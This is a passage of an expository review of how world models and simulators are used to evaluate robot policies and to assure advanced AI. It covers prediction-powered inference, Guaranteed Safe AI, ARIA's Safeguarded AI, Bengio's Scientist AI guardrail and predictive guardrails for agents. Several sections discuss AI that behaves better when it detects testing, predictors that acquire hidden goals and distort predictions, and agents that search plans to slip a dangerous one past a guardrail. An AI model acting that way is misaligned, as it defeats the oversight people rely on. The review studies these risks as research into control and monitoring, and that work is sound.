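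The direction of the error can differ even between similar systems. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that pretrained world models underestimated its policies' performance, and that fine-tuning on real runs brought the estimates closer to real performance. The table includes two more comparisons, from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *PlayWorld* (2026).

| Study | Policies | Real trials | Correlation with real success | Main weakness |
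|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 | More than 1,600 | 0.86 (one policy, edited scenes) | Success rates too low |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 540 | 0.98 | Replays recorded actions |
| *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* | 2 | 20 per task | 0.87 after fine-tuning | Success rates too low before fine-tuning |
| *PlayWorld* | Several | 20 per policy | 0.88 | Invented successes can distort results |
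| *DreamTrue* | 4 | None (compared with a physics simulator) | 0.94 (rank correlation) | Average error of 7 percentage points |

The highest correlation in the table comes from an easier test. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* predicted the outcome of a recorded sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to generated images. This tests the world model, but it doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed if the recorded actions come from those trials.

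Small samples also make some of these results uncertain. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 real trials, the 95% confidence interval for its real success rate runs from 27% to 73%. With only three policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. Video models usually refine each prediction over several sampling steps, and using fewer saves computation but can change how the policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two steps, some world models reversed the real ranking of two robot policies.

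Ma and colleagues studied which properties make a video model a good evaluator. They chained 324,000 short generated segments into longer runs. People scored the runs on whether the outcome matched reality and how realistic the video was. Steadier backgrounds correlated with lower scores (−0.45), because a model can keep the background steady by ignoring the robot's actions and generating a still scene. Several models started well but lost track of objects or camera angles within 40 seconds.

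An automated judge adds its own errors to those of the world model, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score the videos on a four-level scale, and it gave the same score as people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos.

Developers of driving systems use generated worlds too. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates only the sensor images, while a conventional simulator calculates traffic and physics. A mistake in the images can mislead the driving policy, but it can't directly change how the vehicles move.

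An average error of 7 percentage points matters little for comparing a policy that succeeds 40% of the time with one that succeeds 80% of the time, but it is far too large for checking that a policy fails less than 1% of the time.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Engineers can measure a simulator's bias by running some scenes both in the simulator and in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Let Y be the real outcome in a scene and f the simulated one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With n paired scenes and N further scenes that the engineer only simulates, the estimated real success rate is

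(average of f over the N simulated scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n paired scenes)

The second term is called the rectifier. Suppose an engineer runs 100 paired trials with these results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 79 | 11 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 9 |

The policy succeeded in 80 of 100 real trials and 90 of 100 simulated ones, so the rectifier is −0.10. If the policy also succeeds in 88% of 2,000 further simulations, the estimate is 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78, with a 95% interval of ±0.07 under a normal approximation. The 100 real trials alone would give 0.80 ± 0.08, and the engineer would need about 139 real trials to match the narrower interval without simulation.

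The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the simulated success rate is added once and subtracted once, so any bias in it cancels. The scenes must all come independently from the same distribution, and the engineer must choose at random which ones to test in reality. Badithela and colleagues compute the intervals with a method that is valid for any number of trials and requires only that the outcomes have known limits.

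A bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't make it wrong. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones but the success rates were still 90% and 80%, the two would disagree in about 26 of the 100 paired trials instead of 12, and the interval would be about ±0.10, wider than without the simulator. The method helps only if Y − f varies less than Y. Extra simulations reduce the uncertainty in the first term but not in the rectifier, so after some point the engineer needs more paired trials to narrow the interval further.

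Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and a physics simulator, using 60 paired trials at a time. They tested the first policy, which had learned to pick up a tomato, on about 120 different objects. Simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and 700 further simulations narrowed the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This saved over 25% of the real trials they would have needed to get the same precision without the simulator. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator didn't help.

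The additional simulations used objects from digital libraries because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The assumption that all scenes come from the same distribution was therefore only approximately true. The researchers suggest trying the method with video models, which can create new scenes faster than a physics simulator. With any simulator, engineers need new paired trials after they retrain the policy, because the simulator's errors may be different for the new policy.

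The method can't reduce the number of real trials needed to rule out rare failures that the simulator misses. Suppose the simulator always predicts success, but the policy fails at random in 1% of real trials. The chance of seeing no failure in n real trials is 0.99ⁿ, however many simulations the engineer runs. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 real trials without a failure, the same number as without a simulator. To certify the policy with fewer real trials, the engineer needs an assumption about how wrong the simulator can be, which is a model claim.

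## Proposals to assure advanced AI with a checked world model

Counting failures is a poor way to certify an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, because even one failed trial is unacceptable. A highly capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Some researchers therefore propose proving that such a system is safe in a model of the world, and having people check that model instead of the system's inner workings.

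### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

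Suppose an AI designs DNA sequences for a laboratory. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The laboratory synthesises a sequence only if the verifier shows that the risk is below a set limit. As with a shield, the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.

The verifier establishes the policy claim if it uses a single world model, and the combined claim if it uses a set of models that covers the uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to include every effect of the AI that matters to the specification. This requirement is a model claim, and most objections to the approach are about whether anyone could establish it.

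They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
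| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dreamer and the video simulators for robots are at level 1. The proof that the small braking network's command always lies between 0 and 1 would count as level 5, because it holds whatever the brakes do. Few useful specifications hold in every world, so engineers would have to mix levels, with stronger models for sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour. Even level 4 needs facts that the laws of physics alone don't determine, such as the facts about human cells that make a molecule toxic.

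A similar scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the system's behaviour it hasn't covered. Standard test suites are at level 2 and automated red-teaming is at levels 4 and 5.

### Why people would check the model

Engineers could instead try to extract a readable policy from the AI and prove that policy safe. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be simpler than the policy in many domains, as in chess, where the rules are much shorter than any description of how to play well. They add that which of the two is easier to make readable in a given domain is an empirical question.

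Checking the model also lets developers reuse a model and a specification for each new AI system, so later systems take less work to verify. Regulators and the public can dispute assumptions that are written down, which they can't do when the assumptions are implicit in training data.

The chess example favours the argument because people invented the rules and know that the list is complete. The rules also cover every move the opponent could make, so nobody has to predict which one the opponent will choose. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, with a model that allows a set of behaviours for each person. This has the usual drawback of a wide error set. If the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a car can be proved safe only if it drives very slowly past every pavement.

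### Objections to relying on a world model

One objection is that open-ended settings are too complex to model. Delgrange points out that current methods for verifying an agent while it learns assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, fully known dynamics, or a small problem. These assumptions fail in open-ended settings, where guarantees are most needed.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the guarantee weakens as (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, just like the coupling bound. An AI that acts once a minute for a year takes 525,600 steps, so to keep the added risk below 1%, ε must be at most about one in 50 million.

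They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. But a verifier needs a model that covers every route to harm, while a dangerous AI needs an accurate model of only one. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read.

Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. That is true, but some strategies depend on more assumptions than others. Real trials depend on the trial conditions being representative, while a proof depends on every relevant part of the model being accurate.

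Another objection is that a proof covers only the modelled world. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs down to the hardware, monitoring the model at run time, and keeping a backup system ready. They also suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. These measures help when errors show up early, but monitoring can do little about a molecule whose harm appears years after its release.

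People may also be unable to audit a model of this size. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence. They hope that language models can write world models as readable programs, and that AI can help people find mistakes in specifications. However, an auditor who reads every line can still miss a false assumption. In the highway problem that Prebet and colleagues studied, the written specification did not show that the simulator's "brake" command could make a car speed up.

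### Cheaper proofs

An older objection is that proofs take too much effort. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a great deal of specialist work. AI has since weakened this objection, and this has reshaped the largest public programme in the field.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, runs the £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme began with the aims of showing that AI can do valuable work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

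ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled a planned strand on specialised AI for writing proofs. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the current director, reports in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18m moved from that strand to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One candidate project in 2025 was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids and water supplies.

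Software is a sensible place to start because a program precisely describes what the computer should do, which leaves less of the world to model. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the work of proof, which grew steeply with the size of the system.

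Ammann expects AI tools to reduce the human labour that formal proofs require. AI systems have already produced a computer-checked proof of a major new result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Human labour is therefore becoming a weaker argument against formal proofs.

This progress doesn't make every safety proof feasible, because a claim about a new neural policy may be false or have no short proof. Ammann thinks it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and favours having AI search for certificates such as barrier functions, which are much easier to check than to find.

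Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't verify the claim about the world model. The proof about braking at 11 m took only one line, and the vehicle still hit the wall. Engineers could then cover larger networks and more complicated error sets, including wet roads and worn brakes. But they would still have to test how weak the brakes can be, and that would take just as long even if AI agents wrote the proofs faster. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to check.

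### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes using a learned predictor to judge an agent's actions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to develop the predictor. The design addresses the risk that a highly capable predictor could acquire goals of its own and distort its predictions to bring about the outcomes it prefers. This risk doesn't arise with a model of a car's brakes.

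Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design, called Scientist AI, in three stages:

1. Software labels the training data so that "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". The predictor then learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.
2. Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of starting assumptions. It never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.
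3. Separate code asks the predictor how likely harm is if an agent takes an action and if the system does nothing. It blocks the action if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a threshold α.

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). If an action raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69. If another action raises the probability from 9% to 10%, the log-odds rise by only 0.12. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second, although the second adds ten times as much risk.

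The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

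Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a random predictor is very unlikely to make. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. These are plausibility arguments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come. The paper specifies what the labelling software must do but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

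One objection is that a predictor's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. In the proposed design, the predictor can support an answer with a chain of plain-language hypotheses, each with a probability, which an auditor can check for signs of hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that this check could miss knowledge the predictor can't put into words.

The theorem also measures safety against the posterior, so it doesn't establish that the posterior is right about the world. If every recorded stop took place on a dry road, an honest predictor might underestimate the risk of a crash in the rain. Bengio and colleagues leave honest mistakes, adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on the predictor outside the theorem's scope. These exclusions matter for a guardrail because an agent that searches thousands of plans for one that passes needs only one honest underestimate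 to get a dangerous plan through, as in ordinary model exploitation.

In his introduction to an April 2026 interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that critics also doubt how well the approach would work in practice and fear it will arrive too late, because the most capable systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio now believes the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its guarantees, which would partly address the concern about falling behind.

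### Predicting what a software agent's actions will do

Simpler guardrails already predict the effects of actions by software agents, which are language models that operate computers. *SafePred* (2026) presents a guardrail that uses a language model as its world model. Before each action, the world model predicts the immediate effect and any later risks. If the prediction shows a violation, the agent revises the action or its whole plan.

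On tasks with long-term risks, SafePred raised the agent's compliance with safety rules from 93.2% to 100% and its task success from 22.7% to 35%. With a generic defence, the agent also reached 100% compliance but completed only 2.3% of the tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of short-term risks, SafePred raised compliance from 54.8% to 97.6%. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that operate mobile phones.

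These figures measure how the agent behaved, and good behaviour doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the predictions separately in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using seven models on recorded runs. A model could have fairly high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases. Several models detected far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

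The researchers also compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents that had to pass a predictive check before acting. The table gives scores out of 100 for safety and task completion on digital office work.

| Agent | No prediction: safety / completion | Optional prediction: safety / completion | Required check: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
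| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The required check made all four agents safer on these tasks, but used over six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In simulated household work, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM.

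Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by altering them for the Qwen agent. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text gave a safety score 3.5 points higher than real predictions did, but lowered completion by 10.5 points. With inverted predictions, completion fell to 13.7 and safety reached 90.1, probably because the agent did too little to break many rules. Some of the apparent benefit of the predictions may therefore come from interrupting the agent.

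In another test, the agent received the actual result of running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the learned predictor. Knowing the true effect of the next action didn't prevent violations later in the task.

### Agents with no separate model

Many capable agents have no separate world model to check. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is competent at a broad enough set of goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment.

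The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a verifier wants to know how often a door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot will push the door 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent robot picks "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30. The verifier can work out the probability from the value of k at which the robot's choice switches, without inspecting the network.

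For an agent that can handle goals with up to n successive subgoals, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal can fall short of the best achievable chance, so with δ = 0.1 the agent's chance is at least 90% of the best. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

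They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

This result could give a verifier a model with a known error bound for an agent that came without a model. But the bound is weak for rare events, which often matter most for safety. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a recovered probability of zero is compatible with a true probability of up to 2.2%. If the warehouse robot had a 2.2% chance of colliding and a 20% chance of finishing its shift on each aisle crossing, it would collide in about 10% of shifts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require an agent that could handle about 2,200 successive subgoals.

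The value of δ is also hard to establish because it compares the agent with the best possible one, whose success rate depends on the dynamics that the verifier is trying to recover. The theorem shows only that the policy contains information about these dynamics, not that the agent plans with the recovered model or is safe in it.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its dynamics never change, and that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and less general agents. For safety, the most problematic assumption in the original theorem is that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Environments with irreversible accidents violate this assumption. For example, a robot that has destroyed itself can't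 return to a working state.
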